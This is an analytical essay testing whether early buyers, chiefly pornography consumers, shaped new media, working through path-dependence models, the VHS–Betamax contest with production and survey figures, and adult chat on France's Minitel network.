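# Did early buyers shape new media? Pornography, videotape, the web and the first markets for AI

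## The claim that early buyers shape a medium, and how to test it

Early commercial demand is the money that customers spend on a new medium while it is still expensive, awkward and little used. Video recorders had such customers in the late 1970s, and the web did in the mid-1990s. Many writers on technology believe that these customers partly shape how the medium develops. Historians and journalists have mostly discussed this idea in connection with pornography. It now arises again for artificial intelligence, where early money has come from erotic and companion chatbots, programming tools for businesses, advertising and government contracts.

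The popular version of the claim is sweeping. The publisher's description of *The Erotic Engine*, a 2010 book by Patchen Barss, credits pornography with speeding the growth of the internet, with making online payment secure and usable, and with the streaming software that news broadcasters came to rely on. *Pornography Drives Technology* (Johnson, 1996), a law journal essay, had already traced pornography's influence from movable type through photography, paperbacks, videotape and pay television to the internet. Johnson was arguing against censorship of the internet and wanted society to regard online pornographers as explorers, and so had some reason to include cases that fit the claim and pass over those that didn't.

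The scholarly version of the claim is narrower. Coopersmith (2000), in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, argues that pornography gave people a reason to buy new communication devices despite their high initial cost, because the devices offered easier access and what felt like more privacy. As a technology matures and prices drop, the importance of pornography "diminishes relatively, but not absolutely", meaning that sales may keep rising while their share of the total shrinks. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, an account of Coopersmith's work, traces this pattern across several devices. After the Second World War, camera shops quietly rented out stag films for 8mm projectors, and a government report on obscenity described these films as a catalyst for sales of projectors, screens and cameras. In 1978 a business reporter called it an open secret that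 sex was the biggest market for camcorders, which later became a product for families with children.

The claim is mainly about timing. Early buyers can matter a great deal for five years and hardly at all afterwards, and the medium may still end up where it would have without them.

Two books tell the story at length. In *Obscene profits* (2000), Frederick Lane, a lawyer who specialises in internet matters, follows the sellers from phone sex to the first online businesses. The other book, by Barss, seems more careful than its publisher's description. According to Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, Barss rejected as a myth the story that pornography killed Sony's Betamax video format, but concluded that buyers of pornography kept home video alive in 1979, when fewer than 1% of American households owned a recorder. These are separate claims, so one can be true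 without the other.

### Four claims in one story

The idea that early buyers shape a medium combines four claims. The adoption claim is that an early group made a medium spread sooner or faster. Barss makes this claim about video recorders, arguing that people who wanted to watch pornography at home paid high prices for machines and tapes, which kept manufacturers and rental shops going while the market was small.

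The format claim is that early buyers decided which competing design won. The usual example is VHS against Betamax. Accounts of the later contest between HD DVD and Blu-ray show how loosely people handle this claim. Digital Trends recalls that many predicted HD DVD would win because pornography producers preferred it, but Blu-ray won. Bakker and Taalas (2007), however, had reported in *The Irresistible Rise of Porn* that the big companies preferred Blu-ray.

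The infrastructure claim is that early buyers' money or needs produced tools that others later used. Adult websites had to persuade strangers to type in a card number, and American Heritage credits pornographers with some of the systems that verify online payments.

The popular story tends to leave out the rules claim, which is that early buyers' presence led to norms, laws or policies that outlasted them. An example would be that American regulators first called for electronic age checks because of telephone sex lines, and lawmakers later turned to the same methods for the web.

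Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. Early buyers might speed up a medium's growth without changing its direction, or their only lasting effect might be a law.

### An adoption race in numbers

In most markets, the first customers have little lasting influence. The main reason to expect otherwise in communications is the network effect, by which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it or make things for it. In such markets, "popular products are inherently more valuable" (Katz and Shapiro, 1994, *Systems Competition and Network Effects*). A telephone is worth more when friends have one, and a video recorder when shops stock tapes for it.

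Network effects can lead to path dependence, in which an early choice persists because people build later choices on it. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had probably not much more than 5,000 typewriters with this layout. Later that decade, teachers of the new method of touch typing taught it on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though newer machines no longer needed it.

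The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody minds which side of the road to use. When one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and something as small as a dog in the road may decide which side that is.

The model works the same way for two video formats, A and B, with buyers who arrive one at a time. Half of the buyers prefer A. At the start, an A machine is worth 10 to them and a B machine 8. For the other half, these values are reversed. Each sale of a format adds 0.1 to its value for every buyer. These payoffs are Arthur's, as reproduced in Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*. Once A leads by more than 20 sales, that lead adds more value than the 2 points by which some buyers prefer B, so everyone buys A from then on.

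Until that point, each new customer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the race as a random walk between two barriers, here a lead of 21 sales for A and a lead of 21 for B. If A is ahead by *d* sales, its chance of winning is (*d* + 21)/42. We can now add ten early customers who have a special reason to want a machine.

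| What the ten early customers do | A's lead afterwards | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| All buy A | 10 | about 3 in 4 |
| Five buy A, five buy B | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| All buy A when A already leads by 21 | 31 | certain before they came |

Buyers in Arthur's model must choose one format or the other, so the model applies only to the claim about formats. To include adoption, suppose that ordinary households buy nothing until some machine is worth at least 10.5 to them. Without early customers, no machine reaches that value and the medium fails. Five early sales of each format raise its value to 10.5 for the households that prefer it, so the market starts, with the odds between A and B still even. Ten early sales of A determine both whether the medium spreads and which format it uses, because households that prefer A begin to buy at once, while those that prefer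 B wait until A has 25 owners and then buy A.

Real markets have more ways to avoid early accidents than the model allows, because its buyers look only at past sales and no company owns or promotes either format. Puffert describes an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis: the owner of a promising format can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, and buyers with some foresight can avoid a bad standard. They also found that the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most 2 to 6 per cent more efficient than QWERTY. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor in new and untested markets, so early accidents can still affect the outcome. Much of this dispute is about whether markets get stuck with an inferior design, which is a side issue here because early buyers who tipped a market towards the better design would still have influenced it.

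The argument needs a counterfactual, an account of what would probably have happened without the buyers in question. Puffert gives a good example from the railways. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches from the coal tramways where he had worked and used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, the worldwide history of railway gauge would have been different. This counterfactual is persuasive because it has a definite alternative and a moment when the choice was open. The publisher's remark that online payments would be more primitive without pornography is less persuasive because it has neither.

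### How early buyers could leave a mark

The most obvious way for early buyers to shape a medium is by paying high prices, because sellers spend some of the proceeds on development. American Heritage reports that Virtual Dreams put half of its $700,000 monthly profit into improving its interactive video. Such spending supports the infrastructure claim only if the results reached people outside the trade, and one firm's budget can't show whether they did.

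Early buyers can also shape a medium by using it, even if they pay little. Arthur borrowed the phrase "learning by using" to describe how suppliers improve a technology with the experience gained as it spreads. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once designs were flying. Early customers expose faults and show suppliers what people will put up with. How much suppliers learn depends on whether they are watching, and the lessons may not apply to later customers who want something else.

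The remaining route is through objections to a medium's first uses, which can lead lawmakers, banks or business partners to impose restrictions that may bind everyone who comes later. Bill Asher, president of the adult video company Vivid, told PBS of meetings with some of the biggest internet companies, which wanted a share of Vivid's revenue until a board member objected and the deal died. The Digital Trends article suggests that pornography may have held back video on demand in the same way, by giving mainstream studios a reason to avoid cable's pay-per-view services. That is an opinion without supporting figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and its effect is the opposite of what the adoption claim predicts.

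### Four tests

One test is whether the buyers came first, because customers who arrive after a format has locked in change nothing, however many they are (see the last row of the table). But being first is weak evidence by itself. American Heritage cites a historian's finding that prostitutes were the main home users of answering machines in the 1950s, when a machine cost $800, but that alone doesn't show that they shaped the answering machine.

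One test is how large a share of revenue or use early buyers accounted for, and the two shares can differ. In the 1997 Los Angeles Times article *Adult Video Revenue Is Put at $4.2 Billion a Year*, the head of the industry's trade organisation said that renting an adult video cost about $1 more than the average rental of $2.76. At those prices, a quarter of rental revenue would mean only about 18 per cent of rentals. Revenue is the better measure for arguments about money for building, and use is better for arguments about learning.

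The hardest test is whether another group would have bought if the early buyers had not. In the adoption race, the ten early customers have the same effect whether they want pornography or football. If another group was ready to buy at nearly the same price, the first group only brought adoption forward, perhaps by very little. There is often no record of what the other group would have done, so the best available evidence is usually what it bought soon afterwards.

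One question is whether the effect lasted. Coopersmith's pattern suggests that the buyers' share will fade, so a small share today does not refute an early influence. A format, a tool or a law might survive. The adoption claim can be true even if nothing survives, because a medium arriving three years early is a real effect, but the rules claim by definition requires some lasting trace.

### Handling the industry's figures

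Pornography's share is hard to measure because the sales figures are poor. The GW Hatchet (2002), a student newspaper, compared estimates of annual sales that differed more than fivefold: about $14 billion from The New York Times Magazine, $10 billion from the consulting firm Forrester Research, and $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion from Forbes. "No one has accurate figures", an editor at the trade magazine Adult Video News told the newspaper. The magazine later put 2005 revenue at $12.6 billion, but nobody could independently verify that figure, according to ABC News' *Is Porn a Growing or Shrinking Business?* (2006).

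Some figures seem to have grown as they were repeated, and an estimate for websites may well have become an estimate for the whole industry. HispanicAd's *Is the Sex-Entertainment business shrinking?* describes a 1998 Forrester report that covered only online adult content and estimated it at $750 million to $1 billion. Computerworld's *Net porn's in rude health* applies Forrester's $1 billion to the American "adult entertainment market", and by 2002 the Hatchet was attributing to Forrester a figure of $10 billion for the whole industry. Harvard's *Pervasive, Popular, Profitable, and Private* reports that the New York Times Magazine had by then placed $10 billion at the low end.

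Accounts of Lane's *Obscene profits* (Routledge, 2000) also disagree about the size of the pornography business. The publisher's online description gives $10 billion, the book's jacket gives $20 billion, and Tiffany's magazine review, *Book 'Em* (2000), gives $1 billion. Bakker and Taalas attribute to Lane a total of at least $10 billion, including $1 billion to $2 billion from websites. That probably explains Tiffany's figure, but the jacket's $20 billion remains unexplained.

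Such estimates are still usable if one checks what they cover and who did the counting. Asher thought the total lay between $4 billion and $10 billion, depending on what one includes in the industry. The $4.2 billion in the Los Angeles Times at least has a known method, a poll of video retailers by Adult Video News, but a trade magazine has an interest in a large answer. Counts of something definite, such as tapes sold or minutes online in a given year, are safer than annual dollar totals. A number with no stated origin, such as Computerworld's "up to 80 percent of all traffic" for the early to mid-1990s, is best left out of the argument.

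The next step is to check whether a conclusion holds across the whole range. Computerworld reports that Forrester's $1 billion figure for online pornography was about a tenth of all online commerce in 1998. Even if the true figure was twice that, other merchants still took four-fifths of the money. So pornography may have been a large source of business for the web's payment systems in 1998, but it was very unlikely to have been the main one. This could have been quite different in 1995.

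## Pornography, videotape and the contest between VHS and Betamax

The most familiar form of the format claim is that pornography decided the contest between VHS and Betamax, the two main home video formats of the late 1970s. Sony began selling Betamax recorders in Japan in spring 1975 and in the United States in February 1976. JVC, a smaller Japanese firm that belonged to the large electronics company Matsushita, released VHS in October 1976. The machines did much the same job, but neither could play the other's cassettes. In the popular account, Sony kept pornography off Betamax while JVC allowed it on VHS, and buyers chose VHS to get it.

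*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives the yearly output of VHS and Betamax and the dates on which each side lengthened its recording time.

| Year | Betamax output | VHS output | VHS share | Longest recording by year's end (Betamax / VHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20,000 | none | 0% | 1 hour / none |
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 39% | 1 hour / 2 hours |
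| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 44% | 2 hours / 4 hours |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 60% | 3 hours / 4 hours |
| 1979 | 851,000 | 1,336,000 | 61% | 4.5 hours / 6 hours |

Betamax output rose until 1984, when Sony and its partners made six million machines. VHS makers produced 23 million that year, or 80 per cent of the total, and by 1988 Betamax had almost disappeared.

### How VHS took the lead

VHS and Betamax were similar designs. Both grew out of the U-Matic, a larger Sony machine that sold mainly to schools and other institutions, and Sony, JVC and Matsushita had agreed in 1970 to share their video patents. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, puts Betamax's original advantage in picture detail at about 4 per cent. Sony gave up that advantage in 1977 when it slowed the tape to double the recording time.

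Cusumano and colleagues attribute the outcome mostly to how the companies treated possible partners between 1974 and 1977. Sony wanted allies, but on its own terms. When it showed a prototype to the American company RCA in September 1974, and to Matsushita and JVC that December, it had already begun tooling up to make the machine, so the others could accept or reject the design but not change it. They rejected it, partly because the cassette held only an hour. RCA had given 200 of its own experimental recorders to American customers earlier that year and had concluded that a home machine needed at least two hours of recording time. Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, and Sony turned it down. Sony also refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, which Hitachi would have needed at first. Sony's head, Akio Morita, later said it was a mistake not to have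 worked harder to gather a "family" of companies behind Betamax.

JVC supplied finished machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, let its partners help refine the design, and signed up most of the European brands not committed to Philips, the Dutch company with a third format. Matsushita publicly adopted VHS in January 1977.

The next month RCA, which was looking for a Japanese supplier, asked Matsushita for a recorder that "could record a football game". That meant at least three hours, and VHS ran for two. Seventy Matsushita engineers doubled the recording time in two months by halving the width of each track on the tape and running the tape more slowly. JVC staff objected that this spoiled the picture. By the end of March Matsushita had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 four-hour machines that year. General Electric and three other American brands then joined the VHS side because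 they thought RCA's choice would probably become the American standard. Sony did not pass four hours until March 1979, a year and a half after Matsushita's machine appeared.

Matsushita also built far more factory capacity than Sony. By 1978 the VHS makers could produce 126,000 machines a month, 100,000 of them at Matsushita, while the Betamax group could produce 65,000. When RCA announced a price cut in August 1977, Zenith, which sold Betamax machines in the United States, was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita. VHS's share jumped from 44 to 60 per cent the following year.

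### What pornography would have had to do

Pornography could have tipped this race only by pulling buyers towards one format, and there is little sign that it did. According to Digital Trends, Barss found plenty of X-rated Betamax tapes, and Sony restricted only material it produced itself. Hall suspects that the legend grew out of Sony's refusal to copy adult films at its own duplication plants, a minor obstacle because independent firms would copy them. A member of the adult industry recalled in a Computerwoche trade article that the industry had released films on both VHS and Betamax from the start. In the simple adoption race of the previous section, early customers who split evenly between the formats do not change the odds of either one winning.

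Even if adult tapes favoured VHS, they would have had to sway many buyers to account for the lead it took in 1978. VHS outproduced Betamax by 284,000 machines that year, so the gap would have closed if 142,000 buyers had chosen Betamax instead. Japan exported 973,000 recorders in 1978 and sent about 60 per cent of its exports, a little under 600,000 machines, to the United States. If the 142,000 buyers were all American, about one American buyer in four would have had to choose VHS over Betamax for the sake of pornography. But trade surveys cited by Cusumano and colleagues found that three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no prerecorded tapes, so nearly everyone who did buy them would have had to choose VHS for that reason.

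Betamax was still ahead in 1977, and the companies' own moves are enough to explain what followed, though a smaller push that year might have had a growing effect. Cusumano and colleagues found that differences in the supply of prerecorded tapes mattered little to buyers until the early 1980s. Most people used their recorders to tape broadcasts, and shops sold blank cassettes in both formats.

Tapes did matter later, when rental shops spread in the 1980s and stocked the format most customers owned, which gave new customers a reason to buy it. VHS already brought in an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of American cassette dealers' revenue in 1980. Betamax's share of the American market fell from 41 per cent in 1980 to a little over 15 per cent in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats*, and nearly 40 per cent of video merchants in one poll dealt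 only in VHS. Cusumano and colleagues think the tape trade hastened Betamax's end and removed its chance of surviving as a second format, but that VHS would probably have won in the long run anyway.

Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated the strength of indirect network effects, which work through the supply of tapes, and found that they played a significant part in the contest. He also found that Betamax would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had pushed its machines aggressively at the start.

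Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, built a model in which buyers choose between formats while manufacturers set prices, and applied it to American data from 1981 to 1988. VHS's network advantage accounted for at least 70.3 to 86.8 per cent of the logarithm of its sales relative to Betamax in each year. For example, if VHS outsold Betamax by four to one and the network advantage explained 70.3 per cent of the logarithm of that ratio, VHS would have led by only about 1.5 to one without it. At 86.8 per cent, the lead would have been about 1.2 to one.

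Neither study gives much support to the idea that pornography helped VHS win. Ohashi's result allows for adult films to have mattered from 1978, if more of them were available on VHS than on Betamax. But Park finds that in the early 1980s VHS's advantage came mainly from its expected growth, meaning that buyers chose the format they thought others would choose. VHS already had two-thirds of world output by 1981, so Park's estimates explain how its lead grew better than how it began.

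### Did pornography sell the first recorders?

The adoption claim is better supported, because pornography dominated the early trade in recorded tapes. American Heritage reports that Coopersmith found X-rated titles made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold in the first few years after 1977. Gallup put the figure at 60 per cent in 1979, according to *Report on Home Video* (Lennon, 1980), a digest of trade news and surveys for the Canadian government.

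But more than half of a small trade may still be a small number of people. The three-quarters of owners who bought no recorded tapes are unlikely to have bought the machine to watch them. If that is right, pornography could have brought in at most 25 per cent of owners. The true share was probably lower, since some tape buyers wanted only ordinary films.

How much lower depends on how many tapes each kind of buyer bought. If buyers of adult tapes and other buyers each bought the same number, Gallup's 60 per cent implies that 15 per cent of owners bought adult tapes. If buyers of adult tapes bought twice as many each, then out of every 100 tapes, 30 people would have bought the 60 adult ones and 40 people the rest. Buyers of adult tapes would then have been three-sevenths of tape buyers, or about 11 per cent of owners.

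Lennon reports a second survey, from spring 1980, that gives a looser bound. In this survey, by the International Tape Association and Time magazine, half of all VCR owners had bought recorded tapes.

| Assumption | Owners who bought adult tapes |
|---|---|
| A quarter of owners bought tapes, and all of them bought pornography | 25% |
| A quarter bought tapes, and adult buyers bought as many each as others | 15% |
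| A quarter bought tapes, and adult buyers bought twice as many each | about 11% |
| Half of owners bought tapes, and all of them bought pornography | 50% |
| Half bought tapes, and adult buyers bought as many each as others | 30% |

The higher figure may be closer to the truth by the end of 1979. Waterman, in *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*, reports that dealers received 2.6 million recorded cassettes and 10 million blank ones that year. One trade estimate in Lennon's digest puts the number of recorders at about 1.1 million at the start of 1980. If a quarter of owners bought recorded tapes, they would have bought nine or ten each, at a time when a feature film cost about $55. Some tapes must have stayed on dealers' shelves or gone to rental clubs, but that still seems like a lot for the average buyer to spend.

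Borrowing loosens the bound further, because a man could buy a recorder to watch pornography and never pay for a tape. Some of the dealers Lennon lists ran exchange services for cassettes, and rental clubs began to open in 1979. Copying was common too. A cable television journal estimated that people in Oklahoma City were making around 5,000 copies of films from pay television each month. None of this shows how many people borrowed pornography, and owners may not have told interviewers that they did.

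Buying an adult tape doesn't show that the buyer bought the recorder for it, and other evidence suggests a lower estimate. Gallup concluded in 1979 that owners would buy programmes but that programmes were not yet reason enough to buy a machine. In autumn 1978 the ratings firm Arbitron asked 300 owners why they had bought their recorders. Just over half wanted to record programmes while they were at work or asleep, and the other main reasons also concerned recording. Arbitron warned that the owners were not a random sample.

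At the other extreme, the Los Angeles Times quoted the head of the adult industry's trade organisation as saying that 70 per cent of people who bought a recorder in its first three years on the market gave watching adult films at home as a primary reason. The article names no survey behind the figure. If he were right, and three-quarters of owners bought no recorded tapes, at least 45 per cent of owners bought an expensive machine largely to watch adult films but never bought a recorded tape. It is unlikely that so many relied on borrowed tapes.

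### What the market would have lost without them

About 15 per cent seems a fair guess for the share of buyers in the late 1970s who would not have bought a recorder without pornography, and 30 per cent is possible by 1980. According to Waterman's figures, American sales of recorders rose from about 500,000 in 1979 to 800,000 in 1980, an increase of 60 per cent. At that rate, losing 15 per cent of buyers would have set the market back about four months, and losing 30 per cent about nine months.

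This assumes that everyone else would have bought at the same pace and that nobody would have given up on the product meanwhile. Barss argues that the second assumption fails because the market in 1979 was weak enough to need every customer it had. Some evidence supports him. Robert Gerson, an editor at the newsletter Television Digest, told a trade seminar that autumn that sales of 500,000 a year might be "the ceiling at these prices". In January, Television Digest (1980) forecast sales of 550,000 for 1980, well below the figure Waterman records.

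But Gerson was talking about price, and prices fell. By early 1980 Sanyo had a machine listed at $695, and Waterman attributes the growth of the following years largely to steadily cheaper recorders. The manufacturers did not depend on American tape buyers either. Almost half of Japan's output stayed in Japan in 1977, and in a small Japanese survey the next year nearly 99 per cent of owners used their machines to record broadcasts. From 1980 to 1982 Europe took more of Japan's exports than the United States did. By 1983, 29 per cent of British homes had a recorder, compared with 10 per cent of American homes. Cusumano and colleagues attribute Europe's lead to its having fewer television channels, and add that the British were already used to renting their television sets. Losing its pornography customers would probably have slowed the American market, but it seems unlikely that the recorder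 would have failed without them.

The effect on tape shops may have been greater. Video King, a rental library in Lennon's digest, reported that adult films made up about 6 per cent of its titles, 30 per cent of the tapes it sold and 65 per cent of its dollar volume. It marked them up by almost 100 per cent, and ordinary films by 8 to 13 per cent. The 65 per cent figure looks too high, since at those markups and equal wholesale prices adult tapes would have brought in about 45 per cent of revenue. Even so, they must have earned most of the profit, and that could well have decided whether a small dealer stayed open in 1979.

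A 2016 book by Peter Alilunas, a historian of adult film, argues that adult video was a key part of the wider home video revolution, according to the University of Oregon's profile *Peter Alilunas*. That seems right for video shops, but a second sales channel was growing without pornography. Fotomat, a chain of 3,700 photo-processing kiosks, began renting Hollywood films in 1979 and chose to stay out of the X-rated market.

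### Which tapes came first

According to American Heritage, sexually explicit tapes reached the shops in 1977 and ordinary Hollywood releases followed in 1978. The 1978 date is doubtful, because Magnetic Video, the first company to offer feature films on cassette, signed its contract with Twentieth Century Fox in 1977, though Lennon gives no date for the first sales. By 1978 RCA was including two of the company's cassettes with every recorder it sold. Adult tapes may therefore have come first, but by a year at most.

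Manufacturers had made about 305,000 Betamax and VHS recorders by the end of 1976, before either kind of prerecorded tape was in the shops. The earliest buyers were paying to record television.

### The shrinking share

Adult tapes' share of sales began to fall almost at once. By 1980 one retailer, That's Entertainment, said they had dropped from 85 or 90 per cent of its tape sales to 75. Another, Sounds Unlimited, reported a fall from 50 per cent to 35. A third blamed the decline on competition from new titles and said the novelty had worn off.

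By 1983 adult films were 14 per cent of the wholesale volume of recorded cassettes, according to Waterman. If that means cassettes rather than dollars, dealers bought about 1.3 million adult tapes that year, out of 9.5 million. Gallup's 60 per cent of the 1979 total would be about 1.6 million. On these figures, sales of adult tapes stayed roughly level or fell slightly, while sales of all other tapes rose from about one million to more than eight million. Annual sales of recorders grew from 500,000 to 4.1 million over the same four years, so pornography played very little part in home video's growth into a mass market.

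Sales figures cover only part of the market, because by then rentals made up 80 to 99 per cent of shops' transactions. The Los Angeles Times reported that pornography made up about 14 per cent of cassette sales in 1984, worth some $100 million, but an estimated 25 per cent of rentals. Customers had less reason to buy an adult film they wanted to see only once.

In 1987 the Los Angeles Times pointed out that USA Today and Billboard had drawn opposite conclusions from one survey of 800 video stores. The proportion of stores carrying X-rated tapes had dropped from 82.9 per cent in 1985 to 77 per cent in 1986, but in the stores that still carried them, their share of sales had risen from 10 to 12.7 per cent. If the stores were of similar size, adult tapes went from about 8 per cent of all sales to about 10. The steep fall was over by then, and pornography had become a modest but steady part of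 the business. Betamax tapes, meanwhile, had shrunk from 14.6 to 6.5 per cent of the stores' stock.

### The story told again

The legend resurfaced in 2006, when the high-definition discs Blu-ray and HD DVD were competing to replace the DVD. Hall recounts that Ron Wagner of the television company E! Entertainment told Macworld magazine that the pornography industry's support for VHS had killed Betamax, and that E! was backing Blu-ray for the same reason. Others expected the pornography industry to decide the new contest in favour of HD DVD. Steve Duplessie, an analyst quoted in Computerwoche, doubted both the story about Betamax and the forecast, and expected the adult industry to supply whatever format its customers bought.

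Blu-ray beat HD DVD in early 2008. Warner Bros. announced in January that it would stop releasing films on HD DVD, and Toshiba, the format's main backer, gave it up the next month. Sony, a leading backer of Blu-ray, refuses to copy adult films at its Blu-ray plants. It apparently had the same policy at its Betamax plants when Betamax lost to VHS.

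## Adult chat on France's Minitel network

Much of the argument about home video rests on guesses about what people did with their machines. There are better figures for how people used Minitel, the French online service that brought chat, shopping and banking into homes in the 1980s, because it ran on metered telephone lines.

The state telephone administration, the Direction générale des télécommunications (DGT, later France Télécom), opened the Minitel network nationally in 1983, and it ran until 2012. A Minitel was a small terminal with a black-and-white screen, a keyboard and a modem. The customer dialled a four-digit number and typed the short name of a service, such as SNCF for the railways. A gateway at the telephone exchange connected the call to Transpac, a national data network, which carried it to a computer belonging to the company that ran the service. Britain's equivalent,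 Prestel, kept all its content on a Post Office mainframe. According to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3*, a history of early online services, Prestel never reached 100,000 subscribers.

The number a customer dialled determined the rate and who received the money. Revue française des télécommunications (1986), the administration's journal, gives the rates. On 3614, which banks and public information services used, the customer paid 0.77 francs every two minutes, or about 23 francs an hour, and the DGT kept all of it. On 3615, the customer paid 0.77 francs every 45 seconds, or about 62 francs an hour, and the DGT passed five-eighths of that to the company running the service. The 3615 arrangement was called Kiosque, after the newsstands of Paris. It was a form of carrier billing, which American telephone companies also used for sex lines. Customers needed no account or password, and the charge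 appeared on their phone bill without naming the service they had used.

An hour of chat therefore earned the DGT the same 23 francs as an hour of bank enquiries, but it earned the chat company 38 francs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, these companies kept people connected by employing hosts, often young men posing as women, and giving them software for holding several conversations at once. Some companies also used automated hosts.

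### How much of the traffic was chat

The OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), a study of what Minitel could teach governments about internet commerce, gives the fullest figures. It reports that in 1987 users spent 2 million hours a month on "personals", which it also calls sex chat lines. This was close to half of all consumer use.

The study's traffic table supports this once its units are corrected. The table is labelled in millions of hours and lists 48,364 for the two consumer numbers, 3614 and 3615, in 1987. France had about 3.4 million terminals that year, so that total would mean more than 14,000 hours of use per terminal, but a year has only 8,760 hours. The figures must be in thousands, which makes consumer use 48.4 million hours. On that basis, 24 million hours of chat would be 49.6 per cent of consumer use.

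For 1988 and 1992, the OECD gives shares of time instead of hours. Multiplying chat's share of all use by total hours, including time spent on the electronic telephone directory, gives an estimate of the hours spent on chat.

| | 1987 | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services except the directory (million hours) | 48.5 | 55.6 | 78.7 |
| Directory (million hours) | not given | 13.2 | 23.0 |
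| Chat's share of consumer time, without the directory | about half | 34.6% | 26.9% |
| Chat's share of all time | not given | 19% | 15.2% |
| Chat (million hours) | 24 | about 13 | about 15 |

The fall in chat between 1987 and 1988 looks too steep. Total time on 3615, where most of the chat was, dropped by less than 2 million hours, so time on other 3615 services would have had to almost double in a year to make up the difference. The 2 million hours may describe a busy month, or the OECD's sources may have counted chat differently in the two years. If chat's share was the same in 1987 as in 1988, it took about 17 million hours in 1987. It seems safe to say that chat took between a third and a half of consumer time at its peak.

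After 1988, chat seems to have grown slightly in hours but shrunk as a share of total Minitel use. Coopersmith found the same pattern for pornography in other media.

Both the hours and the revenue are estimates. *Minitel* (Reymann) records that when a deputy asked how much adult chat had earned the state in 1987, the minister replied that he could not say, partly because the same company often offered chat, games and information together. Not all chat was sexual, and the DGT's journal mentions people exchanging recipes and playing chess. A later parliamentary question, *Taxe sur les messageries pornographiques* (Isaac-Sibille, 1993), put France Télécom's yearly income from adult chat at about 480 million francs. By the question's figures, that would be a little over a fifth of the turnover of Télétel, as the network was officially called.

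### What put terminals in homes

The adoption claim is weak here because the state had ordered terminals before live chat existed. Resendem's *Quelques jalons concernant la naissance et le développement de la télématique*, a chronology of the project, dates the first order, for 300,000 terminals, to April 1981. Live chat software appeared in November 1982, the month of the second large order.

Households would not pay for a terminal with nothing to connect to, and companies would not build services without customers. The DGT dealt with both problems by creating the first service itself, an electronic telephone directory, and lending terminals free to subscribers in each region where the directory opened. Elsewhere a terminal cost 85 francs a month. There were 530,000 terminals by the end of 1984 and 1.2 million a year later. In *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, Hart (1988) considers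 the free loans probably the most important reason for the system's success. Attempts to sell Minitel abroad support this view, since none offered free terminals on the French scale and none did nearly as well.

The directory also reached more people. In 1988, 85 per cent of Minitel users had consulted it in the previous month. There is no matching figure for chat, but it cost around 60 francs an hour, so its heaviest users must have been a minority who spent a lot.

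Chat did not pay for the launch either. In March 1985 the government put the cost of terminals at 3 billion francs over three years, or about a billion a year. Hart gives total Kiosque revenue for 1985 as 278 million francs, so even if all of it had come from chat and gone to the DGT, it would have covered little more than a quarter of that year's terminals. Minitel first made an annual profit in 1989, after chat's share had fallen. Higher revenue than planned did, however, cut the expected time to recover the cost of the terminals from five years to four, according to Hart.

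Adult chat probably led people to use Minitel more, sooner. In 1989 all services other than chat and the directory took around 50 million hours, slightly more than the 1987 total with chat. Without chat, traffic might therefore have been about two years behind, assuming the other services would have grown at the same pace. The OECD thinks the most popular applications built up a customer base for other services, but it gives no evidence that people who came for chat went on to use other services, such as train booking. If they did, the delay without chat would have been longer.

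### Kiosque was for the newspapers

Kiosque had the strongest effect on who could make money from the network. The DGT created it as a result of a quarrel with the press, not with adult chat in mind.

From 1980 newspaper publishers campaigned against the DGT's plans, fearing they would lose readers and advertising. The most prominent was François-Régis Hutin of Ouest-France, a large regional daily. In autumn 1980 deputies tried to cut 500 million francs for online trials from the telecommunications budget, and gave way only after the government promised a commission to oversee the trials. In July 1981 the publishers reminded a new minister that they opposed advertising in the electronic directory and wanted services that customers paid for. On 3 May 1983 the DGT told 700 companies that it would introduce a Kiosque tariff reserved for the press, which took effect in February 1984.

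*Télétel un peu d'histoire* (*Revue française des télécommunications*, 1985) gives the reasoning. Readers could look things up occasionally and anonymously, without a subscription, and publishers could collect small sums from many people without building a billing system. The article adds that press services were particularly interested.

Minitel's anonymity and per-minute billing suited adult chat even better than news. Anonymity mattered more to chat customers than to people reading headlines, and billing by the minute brought in more money from conversation than from news, which people read quickly. Live chat began at a newspaper, Les Dernières Nouvelles d'Alsace in Strasbourg, where two computer staff wrote the software for the paper's Gretel service, reportedly after watching an intruder move around the system.

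Companies that were not publishers also wanted access to Kiosque. To qualify, some printed sham newspapers, which IEEE Spectrum calls the "ghost press", and others bought access from companies that had it. The state did little to stop this. According to Godfrain's *Minitel*, when a deputy asked whether it was normal to found a publication just to enter Kiosque, the ministry replied that a founder's motives were not its business, though it now wanted applicants to have held a press registration for two years. Adult chat therefore filled a billing system that the DGT had built for others, and made it hard to restrict the system to the press.

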